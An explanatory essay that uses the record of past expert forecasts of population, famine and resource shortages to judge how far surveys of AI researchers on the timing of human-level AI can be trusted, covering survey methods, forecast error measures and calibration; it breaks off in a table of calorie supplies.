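# What failed forecasts of population, famine and resource depletion imply for trusting surveys of AI experts

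## What counts as an expert consensus forecast, and how is one judged?

An expert consensus forecast is a claim about the future that an official body, a panel of specialists or most of a field puts forward or accepts. Governments use such forecasts to plan schools, pensions and energy supplies. Some forecasts from the last century were good, and some of the bad ones are famous. In the 1960s and 1970s, many scientists and public figures expected mass famine within a decade or two, or shortages of oil and important metals. These disasters either did not happen or happened on a far smaller scale than predicted.

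Since about 2010, researchers have surveyed hundreds or thousands of AI specialists at a time, asking when machines will be able to do everything that human workers do. Newspapers and policy papers tend to report the answers as a single year. Because earlier forecasts of famine failed, readers may reasonably wonder how much weight that year deserves.

How far to trust surveys of AI experts depends partly on the reference class, the set of past cases used to judge a new one. The surveys look weak if judged by the record of failed famine warnings, but a good deal better if judged by the United Nations' forecasts of world population, which have mostly been close. Choosing between these comparisons requires knowing what kind of agreement each old forecast rested on and what counts as a wrong forecast.

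### Three kinds of consensus

An official projection is the work of one institution. The United Nations publishes population figures for the world and for every country, and revises them every two years. A small staff produces them with a shared method, and governments and other scientists adopt them as standard. They are a consensus in the sense that most users accept them; nobody polls the world's demographers on whether they agree.

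In an expert panel, each member gives their own number. A long-running example for AI is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, or 15% of those with working addresses (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Analysts compute the "consensus" afterwards, and can do so however far apart the answers are.

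A public warning is a text that prominent people sign or endorse. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), for example, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories warn of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They give no probability or date, and each of them decided only whether to sign.

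A public warning can fail without any signatory having made a bad forecast. A scientist who thinks there is a one in five chance of famine has a strong reason to sign a letter warning of it. If no famine comes, the scientist has nothing to retract, having thought that the more likely outcome. A panel would have recorded the one in five estimate, but the letter records only the signature.

Surveys and signed warnings also differ in who takes part. People sign a warning because they agree with it, and those who disagree aren't counted, so a warning can collect a thousand signatures even if most of the profession disagrees. The ESPAI team tried to avoid this by writing to each researcher individually, offering payment, and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress", according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Some self-selection must remain, since 85% of the people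 invited did not answer, but ignoring a vaguely worded email doesn't indicate a researcher's position in the way that declining to sign a letter may.

A warning is also an attempt to change the outcome. If governments act on it and prevent the disaster, the warning has worked, but outside observers can't easily tell it from a mistaken one.

So the failure of a public warning is weak evidence about expert panels. It counts against a field's judgement if most of the field's specialists privately expected what the warning described. It also counts if the habit of thought that misled the signatories misleads survey respondents now. But someone has to show that link, and embarrassing quotations from famous scientists do not.

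### Projections and forecasts

A projection is a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold. The research institute IPP describes it this way in *Population projections*: "if such trends continue, then such a population will result". By this definition, only an arithmetic error can make a projection wrong. A forecast is a claim about what is likely to happen, so events can contradict it.

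Demographers have sometimes used the distinction between projections and forecasts to disown numbers that proved wrong. Ahlburg and Lutz (1999), in their *Introduction* to *Frontiers of Population Forecasting*, call the distinction false in practice. A demographer could calculate any number of projections but publishes only one or a few, presumably because they seem most likely. Ahlburg and Lutz note that Harold Dorn made the same point in 1950. *The Uncertainty of Population Forecasts*, a chapter in the National Research Council's 2000 review of world population forecasting, describes how the central scenario in a set began as a hypothetical calculation and gradually became a forecast.

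The fairest rule is to treat a projection as a forecast whenever its makers or users consider its assumptions likely. This excludes purely hypothetical exercises, such as calculating future population with birth rates frozen at today's level. The rule is harder to apply to the number of years known copper reserves would last at current rates of use. Whoever calculated that number may have meant it only as a ratio of reserves to use, while many readers took it as a prediction of when copper would run out.

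### Size of error and direction of error

Percentage error is the forecast minus the outcome, divided by the outcome, so it is positive when the forecast is too high. In 1958 the United Nations projected a world population of 6.28 billion for the year 2000. *The Accuracy of Past Projections*, another chapter of the National Research Council's review, compares this with a later estimate of 6.06 billion. The projection was 0.22 billion too high, an error of 3.6%.

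With more than one forecast, there are two ways to take an average, and they can give very different impressions. Suppose two countries each turn out to have 10 million people.

| | Forecast | Outcome | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 11 million | 10 million | +10% |
| Country B | 9 million | 10 million | −10% |
| Average, keeping the signs | | | 0% |
| Average, ignoring the signs | | | 10% |

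The bias, or mean percentage error, is the average of the percentage errors with their plus and minus signs kept. The mean absolute percentage error is the average with the signs ignored. If a forecaster is a tenth too high for one country and a tenth too low for another of the same size, the bias is zero but the mean absolute percentage error is 10%. The forecast for the two countries together, 20 million, is exactly right because the errors cancel. This is one reason why forecasts for the whole world can look much better than the national forecasts that go into them.

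Whether the errors cancel in the combined forecast depends on the countries' sizes. If country A had 100 million people and country B still had 10 million, the same two errors would give a combined forecast of 119 million against an outcome of 110 million, about 8% too high. The bias would still be zero, because the usual calculation gives every country equal weight.

Bias and absolute error call for different remedies. Someone who knows that a group's forecasts are usually 10% too high can lower the next one accordingly, provided the cause of the error still applies. If the errors scatter in both directions, the sensible response is to attach a wider range to the forecast. An argument that moves from "experts were badly wrong" to "the truth will be less dramatic than they think" therefore needs evidence of bias, not just of large errors.

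Many forecasts give a date instead of a quantity. Such a forecast is too early if the event comes after the forecast date, and too late if the event comes before it. Suppose a geologist in 1970 expects a mine to run out in 1990. If it lasts until 2010, the forecast was twenty years too early; if it runs out in 1980, the forecast was ten years too late. If the event never happens, at some point it is more natural to say that the forecaster was wrong about the event itself than that the forecast was too early.

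A forecast that puts an event too late is shown to be wrong as soon as the event happens, but a forecast that it will happen in 2040 can't be shown to be too early until 2040 has passed. A tally of long-range forecasts taken halfway through the forecast period will therefore tend to contain too many "too late" errors.

### How a survey arrives at a year

An AI timeline survey collects pairs of years and probabilities. ESPAI asks mainly about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents judge whether machines could do the work, not whether firms would adopt them, and assume that science continues without major disruption. Half of the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and fill in the number of years until each one; the other half see three horizons (10, 20 and 40 years)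 and fill in the probabilities. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, then average the curves' probabilities for each year to get a single curve. The date people usually quote is the median of this curve, the year in which it reaches 50%.

Some surveys use a simpler method. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). They asked each respondent for the year in which the probability of human-level AI would reach 50%. They reported the median, or middle, answer rather than the average because the years on offer ran from 2012 to 5000, so a few sceptics could move the average far into the future and no enthusiast could offset them. If three people answer 2035, 2050 and 2400, the median is 2050 and the average is about 2162.

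Definitions also vary between surveys. ESPAI also asks part of its sample about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which, for every occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a newer series of surveys that includes superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a wave in which the question on artificial general intelligence leaves out physical work and has two parts. Panelists first give the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. They then give a year, assuming this happens. The median year does not reflect panelists' doubts about whether it will happen this century, so it is not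 directly comparable with an ESPAI date.

The curves involve some guesswork. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that a gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it generally cannot pass through three points, and that respondents never see the curve that analysts fit to their answers. Averaging also hides disagreement. If one expert gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2060 and another gives 90%, the average is 50% and 2060 becomes the headline year, although neither expert thinks the chances are even.

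### Ranges and calibration

The usual remedy is to report a range along with the middle value. The interquartile range, the span between the 25th and 75th percentiles, measures how far panel members disagree when it is applied to all their answers, and how unsure one person is when it is applied to that person's probabilities. The two uses are easy to confuse, but a panel of confident people who contradict one another would have a wide range across the panel and a narrow range for each member. Adamczewski recommends showing both the spread between experts and the uncertainty in the combined curve, and advises against reducing the result to one year.

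A forecaster is calibrated if events to which they give a certain probability happen about that often. The National Research Council applies this test to ranges. If a forecaster claims 75% coverage, the outcome should fall inside the range about 75% of the time. For a long time official population projections could not be tested this way, because the UN published high and low variants without saying how likely the outcome was to fall between them. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz argued in 1981 that demographers cannot be held responsible for inaccuracy twenty years ahead, but can be held responsible for warning the public how large the error is likely to be (quoted in Lutz and Goldstein 2004).

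Calibration is hard to check for human-level AI because the event will happen once at most. A respondent who gives even odds by 2060 has not made a mistake if it comes in 2035 or in 2090. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, notes that experts necessarily lack a track record on this question. A partial solution is to check forecasts of many smaller events. In 2023 ESPAI also covered 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. If the panel is calibrated, about half of such milestones should arrive before the year by which it gave them a 50% chance. That result would be encouraging, but it would not show that the panel can judge when machines will do everything.

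### Three suspected causes of error

Critics of the old forecasts often blame extrapolation or the neglect of adaptation. Extrapolation assumes that a past trend will continue unchanged, so it fails when the trend changes. Adaptation means the changes in behaviour, technology, prices or policy that people make in response to the pressure being forecast. A forecaster who holds copper use constant while copper becomes more expensive leaves out the recycling, substitutes and new mines that the higher price will encourage.

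Groupthink is agreement that comes from forecasters following one another rather than from independent evidence. If a thousand experts all rely on the same influential paper, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the paper itself. Asking people separately and anonymously, as ESPAI does, reduces the pressure to conform but cannot undo the influence of what they have already read and heard from colleagues. In a Delphi study, anonymous experts answer in rounds and see the group's answers and reasons before revising their own. This lets them learn from each other's arguments, but they may also drift towards the middle just because others are there.

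## How accurate were expert forecasts of population?

Population forecasts are one of the longest records of expert forecasting that can be checked against later data, such as censuses. The United Nations has projected the world's population since 1951, and some national projections are older. These forecasts, mostly official projections, have done well on world totals and much less well on births, deaths and single countries. In the 1930s and 1940s, shortly before the baby boom, many leading demographers expected Western populations to stagnate or shrink.

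### How demographers project a population

Official projections mostly use the cohort-component method. A cohort is a group of people born in the same period, and the components are births, deaths and migration. As Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, describes the UN's version, demographers start from a base population, an estimate of how many males and females there are in each five-year age group. They then move it forward five years at a time:

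1. They multiply each age group by the share of its members who should survive the next five years. The survivors become the next age group up.
2. They multiply the number of women in each childbearing age group by an assumed birth rate for that age. The babies who survive become the new youngest group.
3. They add the people who move in and subtract those who move out, by age and sex.
4. They take the result as the new base population and repeat the steps.

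If a country has 1 million women aged 20 to 24 and 99.5% of them survive the next five years, it will then have 995,000 women aged 25 to 29, not counting migration. If they have 0.1 births each per year, that adds about 500,000 babies over the five years.

The steps are arithmetic, but the rates they use must be forecast. The most important is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at today's birth rates for each age. Without migration, a population replaces itself in the long run at about 2.1 children per woman where few people die young, and at a somewhat higher rate elsewhere. The UN publishes several projections with different fertility assumptions. Evaluators usually test the medium one because users tend to take it as the best guess.

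Populations change slowly, which makes them easier to forecast. Everyone who will be over 30 in thirty years is already alive, and most people alive today will still be alive then. The National Research Council cites a World Bank projection in which about half of the people alive in 1998 would still be living in 2050. So even a demographer who forecasts births badly can get most of the total right.

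Forecasts of world population also benefit because national errors partly cancel. Migration does not affect the world total, since one country's emigrant is another's immigrant. This helps because migration is hard to predict. The National Research Council found that forecasters got even the direction of a country's net migration right in only 60% of cases.

Errors in births and deaths also tend to offset each other. In *Visible and Invisible Sources of Error in World Population Projections*, Bulatao reanalysed seven UN and World Bank forecasts made between 1973 and 1994. In 41% of cases the forecasters projected too many births and too many deaths, and in another 20% they projected too few of both. A likely reason is that economic development lowers both birth and death rates, so forecasters who underestimate development overestimate both.

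### The record for the year 2000

The National Research Council's 2000 evaluation compared UN projections for the year 2000, made from 1958 onwards, with a later estimate of 6.06 billion. The errors averaged 2.8%. The 1958 projection was 3.6% too high. The 1968 projection was 7% too high, and no other was off by more than 4%. These errors are small for forecasts made up to four decades ahead, and are comparable to the undercount in some national censuses.

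All of these projections were too high, mainly because fertility in several countries fell faster than UN demographers expected and faster than earlier trends suggested. The errors show a real bias, but they are weaker evidence than independent errors would be, because the same office made all the projections with similar methods and similar assumptions about where birth rates were heading. They may be closer to one mistake that the UN took decades to correct.

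The population figures used to judge forecasts are also estimates. The UN has since raised its figure for the 2000 population to about 6.15 billion, which would cut the 1958 forecast's error to roughly 2%. This may partly explain why Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) found no projection since 1968 off by more than 5%, while the National Research Council had found one off by 7%.

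Percentage error in the total is a lenient measure, because it credits forecasters with people who were already alive when they made the forecast. A harder test divides the error by the population growth after the forecast. The world had about 2.9 billion people in 1958 and added about 3.16 billion by 2000. The UN's error of 0.22 billion is 7% of that growth, about twice its percentage error in the total. The UN's calculation started from 1950, when there were about 2.5 billion people, and measured from then the error is about 6%.

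The UN's 1968 projection does considerably worse on this test. It started from a 1965 population of about 3.3 billion and overshot the 2000 population by about 0.42 billion. The world added about 2.8 billion people over those 35 years, so the UN overestimated the increase by roughly 15%.

Keilman's tables also suggest that the 1958 projection was partly lucky, because its errors in births and deaths partly offset each other. For the late 1980s, the UN had assumed about ten more births a year per 1,000 people than actually occurred, and almost eight more deaths. Subtracting the error in deaths from the error in births gives the error in the assumed growth rate. Until 1975 that rate was too low by about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year, because death rates fell much faster than the UN expected. From 1975 to 1990 it was too high by about a quarter of a point, because the error in births had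 become larger than the error in deaths. The projected total therefore fell behind the real one, then overtook it not long before 2000.

The 1968 projection followed a similar path, with a growth rate that was too low until 1975 and too high afterwards. Its figure for 1980 was almost exactly right, at 4.46 billion against an actual 4.44 billion, but its figure for 2000 was 7% too high. Someone who checked the projection in 1980 would have had good reason to trust it and no sign of the later error.

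### Countries, ages and growth rates

National forecasts show better how well demographers can predict, because errors cancel out less than in world totals. The National Research Council examined nine sets of projections that the UN, the World Bank and the US Census Bureau made between 1972 and 1994. It also calculated how well two very crude methods would have done. One holds each country's population constant, and the other continues the growth rate of the previous five years.

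| Years ahead | Bias of official projections | Mean absolute error of official projections | Mean absolute error, constant growth rate | Mean absolute error, constant population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.8% | 4.8% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 10 | +1.5% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 17.4% |
| 20 | +3.4% | 12.2% | 14.5% | 30.6% |
| 30 | +5.8% | 17.2% | 22.6% | 41.0% |

Demographic expertise improved population forecasts, though at long range its advantage over simply assuming constant growth was moderate. After an adjustment for errors in the starting data, the official projections had about a third less error at 20 years than constant growth, and about two thirds less than constant population. Without the adjustment, constant growth beats the official projections for the first ten years. That comparison is unfair to the experts, because the simple methods start from later estimates of the population, while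 the official forecasters had to use the data of their day and were already off by 3% on average in the starting year.

National population projections for 30 years ahead were off by 17% on average, but too high by only 6% on balance, so lowering every projection by 6% would have removed little of the error. One country in ten had a projection more than 30% too high, and another one in ten had one more than 20% too low.

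Forecasts were more accurate for large countries. The average error 20 years ahead was 4% for countries with at least 100 million people and 19% for those with under 1 million. Forecasters take more care over large countries, and a sudden flow of migrants changes a small population by a larger percentage. But large countries make up so much of the world total that errors in a few of them can determine how accurate a world forecast is. Bulatao found that six countries, the three with the largest overestimates and the three with the largest underestimates, typically accounted for about half of the error in a world forecast.

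Some of these errors came from wrong estimates of the population at the time of the forecast. Nigeria's 1991 census counted 88 million people where demographers had expected 123 million, so earlier projections for Nigeria had started from far too high a number. China's 1953 census showed the opposite error, and the UN had to raise its base figure by 100 million. Estimates of births, deaths and migration at the start of a projection can also be wrong. Bulatao attributes more than half of all error in projections of up to 25 years to these errors and those in the base population combined.

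Errors also differed by age, and were larger for the age groups that depended most on predicted births and deaths. The National Research Council reports that for people aged roughly 15 to 64, who were mostly alive when the forecast was made, errors for major world regions stayed within 2%. For Europe and Northern America, 15-year projections had 12% too many children under 5 and 12% too few people aged 80 and over. Forecasters had assumed too many births and too many deaths among the old, and those errors partly cancel in the total. Some forecasts for industrialised countries had up to 30% too many small children after 15 years. Keilman concludes that these older forecasts gave useful information on age structure for perhaps 10 to 15 years, but not longer.

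Keilman's results for growth rates are similar. The average absolute error in the world's projected annual growth rate was 0.13 percentage points in the first five years of a forecast and 0.31 points 15 to 20 years ahead. A growth rate 0.3 points too high for thirty years produces a population about 9% too large. In the UN's first forecasts, from the early 1950s, the starting population and projected growth were both too low. For the first of these, published in 1951, the UN assumed that the birth and death rates of 1946 to 1948 would continue.

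Forecasts became more accurate in the early decades. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz found that growth-rate errors were about a third smaller in the UN's late-1960s forecasts than in its late-1950s ones. The National Research Council found only weak signs of improvement after 1970 when it compared forecasts of equal length, and Keilman reports only a weak link between accuracy and more sophisticated methods. Corrections could also overshoot. In 1988 the UN assumed a world life expectancy for 1985 to 1990 that was 1.5 years too low, and two years later it raised the assumption to one that was 0.9 years too high.

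### The decline that did not come

Before the UN began forecasting population, the best-known errors were forecasts that were too low. Birth rates in Europe and North America had been falling for decades, and by the early 1930s many countries had too few births to replace their populations in the long run. Demographers concluded from this that growth would soon stop or reverse.

One approach ignored births and deaths and fitted a curve to the total. The American biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed proposed in 1920 that populations follow a logistic curve, an S-shape that rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off at a ceiling. Fitted to the US censuses from 1790 to 1910, their curve is approximately

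population = 197 million ÷ (1 + e^(−0.0313 × (year − 1914)))

In the formula, 197 million is the upper limit on population, 1914 is the year of fastest growth, and 0.0313 sets how sharply the curve bends. Applying the formula to later census years gives the following record.

| Year | Pearl and Reed's curve | US census | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 122 million | 123 million | 0% |
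| 1950 | 149 million | 151 million | −1% |
| 1970 | 168 million | 203 million | −17% |
| 2000 | 185 million | 281 million | −34% |

For thirty years the curve was more accurate than most professional forecasts before or since. Some of that was luck, since a slump in births in the 1930s put the population below the curve and a recovery in the 1940s brought it back. In the late 1960s the population passed the curve's supposedly permanent ceiling. Nobody could have foreseen this from the curve, because a ceiling estimated from a population that has not yet levelled off depends almost entirely on the assumption that it will level off in the expected way.

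Demographers using the cohort-component method also went wrong, because they assumed birth rates would keep falling. In 1935 the British statistician Enid Charles calculated the population of England and Wales a century ahead under several assumptions. If fertility and mortality both kept falling as they had been, the population would shrink from about 40 million to about 4.4 million by 2035. The 2021 census counted 59.6 million. Strictly, the 4.4 million was one of several projections, but Charles had also published a book called *The Twilight of Parenthood*, so readers had reason to take the decline as a serious forecast.

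*The Future Population of Europe and the Soviet Union* (1944), prepared for the League of Nations by the American demographer Frank Notestein and colleagues at Princeton, was the most authoritative projection for Europe. Notestein's group projected that the population of Europe without the Soviet Union would grow from about 400 million in 1940 to about 417 million in 1970, and would by then be declining. The actual population in 1970 was about 460 million, so the projection was about 9% too low. The underlying error was larger, because the projection made no allowance for deaths in the Second World War, an omission that should have made it too high. In 1945 Notestein forecast a world population of 3.3 billion in 2000, 46% below the actual figure, mainly because death rates in poor countries fell far faster than almost anyone expected.

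Pascal Whelpton was the leading American practitioner of the cohort-component method. In 1947 the Census Bureau published forecasts by Whelpton and colleagues. In their medium series, the US population peaked at about 165 million around 1990 and then declined. The actual population passed 165 million in 1955. By then annual births had risen from about 2.3 million in 1933 to more than 4 million, and they stayed above that level until 1964. Fertility rose from just over two children per woman in the mid-1930s to about 3.7 in the late 1950s.

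Demographers could in principle have foreseen part of the baby boom, the births that couples had put off during the Depression and the war. But people also married younger and had larger families than their parents' generation, reversing a trend of more than a century. The forecasters had good data and used the same method the UN uses today, but they mistook a low point in birth rates for the continuation of a decline.

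Some forecasts from the early 1960s were also too low. A 1964 RAND Corporation panel of experts, better known for its predictions about machines, expected a world population of about 5.1 billion in 2000.

### Is the UN still assuming too many births?

In July 2024, the UN projected that the world's population would rise from 8.2 billion that year to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to about 10.2 billion by 2100 (*UN projects world population to peak within this century*, 2024). The 2100 figure is 700 million lower than the one the UN gave a decade earlier. The UN Population Division's home page listed no newer revision in November 2026.

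The UN's confidence that the world's population will peak this century has changed even more. *World population stabilization unlikely this century* (2014), by a group of UN and university demographers, put the chance that growth would stop this century at about 30%. By 2024 John Wilmoth, head of the UN Population Division, put it at about 80%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World population is projected to grow* (2024). Such a large change in ten years, on a question about the next eight decades, suggests that the first probability was more confident than the evidence allowed, even though forecasters should revise their estimates when birth data change.

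Geruso and Spears (2023) write that the entire population science community expects the world's population to begin shrinking within the lifetimes of children born today. Demographers disagree about when the decline will begin and how large the population will be at its peak. In 2020, researchers at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle projected that the population would peak at 9.7 billion in 2064 and fall to 8.8 billion by 2100.

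The economists Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick argue in *Terra Incognita* (2026) that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, which the UN does not expect until around 2050. They fitted a statistical model to fertility in 236 countries and territories since 1950, separating a global trend from country-specific ones. The country-specific trends were downward in 219 cases, and none was levelling off. According to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report, the model projects that population will peak at 9.0 billion in 2056.

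| Projection | Peak population | Year of peak |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 2019 | none before 2100 | 10.9 billion in 2100 and still growing |
| IHME, 2020 | 9.7 billion | 2064 |
| United Nations, 2024 | 10.3 billion | mid-2080s |
| Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026 | 9.0 billion | 2056 |

Much of the dispute is about how many children are being born now. If the UN's estimate of current births is too high, its projection starts too high. The National Research Council traced half of the explained error in past fertility projections to wrong starting levels. When the UN published its 2024 revision, one of its senior officials acknowledged that birth rates in some countries were lower than previously expected.

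Forecasters also disagree about whether very low fertility recovers. In the UN's method, it tends to recover partially. Eberstadt and Norrick (2026), in *Will Nothing Stop the Incredible Global Birth Crash?*, write that demographers assumed for decades that birth rates everywhere would settle at a little over two children per woman, and that this is not happening. *Terra Incognita* allows for only a small rebound. *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100*, part of the Global Burden of Disease project, notes that fertility in some countries has fallen below replacement with no sign of the recovery that some theorists predicted.

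The best argument for expecting some rebound in fertility is that the total fertility rate, which describes a single year, dips when women postpone having children, even if they end up with as many as before. Suppose every woman in a country has two children, but each generation has them a little later than the last. The rate stays below two until the delay stops, then recovers. IHME therefore forecasts completed cohort fertility, the number of children that women born in a given year have had by age 50. *Net benefit of smaller human populations to environmental integrity* explains that this measure is steadier, but that differences between projections come more from assumptions about future fertility and education than from the choice of measure. The IHME projection is also lower than the UN's, so allowing for postponement does not by itself justify the higher figure.

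Past errors support both sides. The UN's projections for 2000 were all too high because fertility fell faster than expected, and the UN has lowered its figure for 2100 in each of its last three revisions. But its projections from the early 1980s assumed too few births in the years that followed, and its figure for 2100 rose from 10.1 billion in the 2010 revision to 11.2 billion in the 2015 one before falling back. Demographers in the 1930s also had good data, a long record of falling births and no sign of recovery, much as Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick have now. Today's decline is far more widespread, reaching poor countries as well as rich ones, which makes a general reversal harder to imagine, though a forecaster in 1935 would have found the baby boom hard to imagine too.

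The rival projections will diverge well before either peak. For 2050, the UN projects about 9.7 billion people, and Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick project at most 9.0 billion. These totals differ by only about 7%, but only the growth after 2024 has to be forecast. The UN expects about 1.5 billion more people, nearly twice the two economists' maximum of 0.8 billion.

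## Did experts agree that mass famine was coming?

The famine forecasts of the late 1960s were wrong mainly about food, and about whether a shortage of it would kill people on a vast scale. They were closer on population. In 1968 the American biologist Paul Ehrlich estimated that the world's population would double in about 37 years, and it took about 43.

Food specialists broadly agreed that poor countries had a serious food problem that would get worse unless governments acted. A smaller group, mostly biologists, claimed that mass famine was already unavoidable, but several leading agricultural economists rejected that claim at the time.

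### The forecasts of the Paddocks and Ehrlich

In *Famine 1975!* (1967), the plant scientist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, forecast that by about 1975 the hungry countries would need more grain than the United States could give away. According to *Threat of Famine*, a 1968 review by the World Socialist Movement, the Paddocks assumed that Canada, Australia and Argentina would supply no significant amounts.

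The Paddocks proposed that the United States ration its food aid by triage, as army doctors do with the wounded when they cannot treat everyone. It would abandon India, Egypt and Haiti as hopeless, leave Libya and the Gambia to manage by themselves, and concentrate on countries that aid could save, such as Pakistan. India alone had about 500 million people, so the forecast depended heavily on one country. According to The PorPor Books Blog, the Paddocks knew about the high-yield wheat that the agronomist Norman Borlaug was breeding but judged that it would not be enough.

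In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968) endorsed triage and made a bolder forecast. He wrote in the prologue that "hundreds of millions of people" would starve to death in the 1970s whatever crash programmes governments began, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. He was less exact in later chapters, where he expected massive famines "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's" and called their scale difficult to guess. He also sketched three scenarios, which he called possibilities, not predictions. In the most cheerful, as many as half a billion people starve before 1985.

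Ehrlich soon roughly tripled his estimate of current yearly deaths and extended his deadline for a much larger famine by up to two decades. In the 1968 edition, he estimated that at least 3.5 million people would starve that year, a "mere handful" compared with the toll "in a decade or so". VOA's *Author of 'The Population Bomb' Revisits Predictions 40 Years Later* quotes a different version of the passage, evidently from a later edition, in which at least 10 million people starve in every year of the 1970s and the far larger toll comes "before the end of the century".

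Ehrlich's case rested mainly on recent harvests. Food output per person in poor countries had stopped rising around 1958, and after the bad harvests of 1965 and 1966 the world had 2% less food per person than the year before. He argued that most unused land was useless for farming and that nobody knew how to farm the sea. He considered the new high-yield seeds the best hope, and cited an estimate by Lester Brown of the US Department of Agriculture that farmers had sown 16 million acres with them in 1967–68. But he thought pests might destroy the new crops, and concluded that planners should accept the pessimistic estimates until the seeds had proved successful.

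Ehrlich's warning was partly advice to be cautious. In the last chapter, he considered what would follow if he was wrong and compared his position to Pascal's wager, because acting would leave people better fed and housed even if the danger turned out to be imaginary. But the prologue presents famine as certain, and the evidence in the rest of the book does not support that certainty.

### What food specialists expected

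American officials were worried before either book appeared. In February 1966 President Lyndon Johnson ordered a scientific inquiry, and in June the State Department's planning staff circulated a draft study, *A Multilateral Approach to the World Food Problem* (Fried, 1966). In his State of the Union address of January 1967, quoted in Hamilton's *The War Against Hunger*, Johnson called the race between food and population the greatest challenge after the pursuit of peace, and said humanity was losing the race.

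The inquiry's panel, part of the President's Science Advisory Committee, reported in June 1967. Hornig (1967) summarised its four basic conclusions in *Letter From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*. The panel called the immediate food supply "critical" and wanted population control to begin at once to help solve the food problem after 1985. Mastering it would take a long effort "unprecedented in human history", involving all American foreign economic aid. The conclusions give no famine date or death toll. They describe what governments would have to do to succeed, whereas Ehrlich argued a year later that it was too late.

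Some academics nevertheless claimed that experts agreed. The plant biologist James Bonner wrote in a 1967 *Science* review of the Paddocks' book that all serious students of the poor countries agreed that famine there was inevitable. In 1970 the philosopher Peter Gunter wrote that demographers almost unanimously expected famine in India by 1975 and in most of the world by 2000. Bonner and Gunter were not demographers or food economists, and they had not polled any.

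USDA economists were among those who disagreed. In 1967 Martin Abel and Anthony Rojko projected that exporting countries would have enough spare capacity to cover poor countries' grain deficits until 1980. Ehrlich complained that USDA staff had shifted from pessimism to "limited optimism" after the good harvest of 1967, and described Brown as extremely enthusiastic about the new seeds.

The economist Theodore Schultz of the University of Chicago had a more general reason for doubt. In *Transforming Traditional Agriculture* (1964) he argued that poor farmers already made good use of their land, tools and seed, and stayed poor because these produced so little. If so, farmers would quickly adopt better seed and fertiliser once it paid them to, and harvests with old methods would be a poor guide to what they could grow with new ones. Schultz criticised both governments and American food aid for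 keeping farm prices low.

Pessimism returned in 1972, when bad weather in several regions cut world food production for the first time in 20 years. Grain prices roughly tripled within two years, and the UN called a World Food Conference in Rome for November 1974. For that meeting, its Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) projected supply and demand to 1985. *World Food Conference* (Biswas and Biswas, 1975) reports that the FAO expected demand for food in developing countries to grow by 3.6% a year, while output had grown by 2.6% a year over the previous 12 years. If output kept growing at that rate, demand would be about 13% above it by 1985. The paper's abstract puts the resulting import need at 85 million tons of food in a normal year.

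The FAO's figure was a projection of a trade deficit, and the deaths would depend on whether anyone filled it. In a December 1974 study, USDA economists expected production to stay slightly ahead of population growth over the next decade, with critical shortages at some times and in some places. D. Gale Johnson, another Chicago economist, argued in *World Food Problems and Prospects* (1975) that governments had made the price spike worse by shielding their own consumers from it, which forced consumers elsewhere to cut back more. He expected food supplies per person in developing countries to keep improving slowly.

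Experts therefore never issued a consensus forecast of mass famine, either in an official projection or through a panel. The public warning of famine had real support among biologists and in the press, while official projections showed a large food gap that governments could close. Nobody surveyed food specialists, so the share who privately agreed with Ehrlich is unknown, but most of those who published detailed projections disagreed with him.

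### The outcome

Famine killed far fewer people in the 1970s than Ehrlich forecast. Famine deaths are hard to count because most victims die of infections and governments often hide the toll. The table therefore gives only rough ranges from historians' estimates.

| Period | Famine deaths | Largest famines |
|---|---|---|
| 1959–1969 | 15 to 45 million | China, Biafra (Nigeria) |
| 1970s | 2 to 4 million | Cambodia, Bangladesh, Ethiopia |
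| 1980s | 1 to 2 million | Ethiopia, Sudan, Mozambique |
| 1990s | 1 to 3 million | North Korea, Somalia, Sudan |

Even 4 million deaths is only 2% of 200 million, the smallest number that "hundreds of millions" can mean. The world death rate fell from about 13 per 1,000 people a year in the late 1960s to about 10 in the early 1980s, although Ehrlich had said it must rise substantially.

The table also includes an error in the opposite direction, because most Western specialists did not know the scale of the largest famine in recorded history until China released population data in the early 1980s. That famine had ended only a few years before these books appeared. Its main cause was the Great Leap Forward, in which the government forced farmers into communes, seized grain on the basis of inflated harvest reports and kept exporting it.

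Food supplies per person improved, though later and less evenly than is usually claimed. *World Agriculture: Towards 2015/2030* gives the FAO's estimates of daily calories available per person.

| | 1964–66 | 1974–76 | 1984–86 | 1997–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2,358 | 2,435 | 2,655 | 2,803 |
| East Asia | 1,957 | 2,105 | 2,559 | 2,921 |
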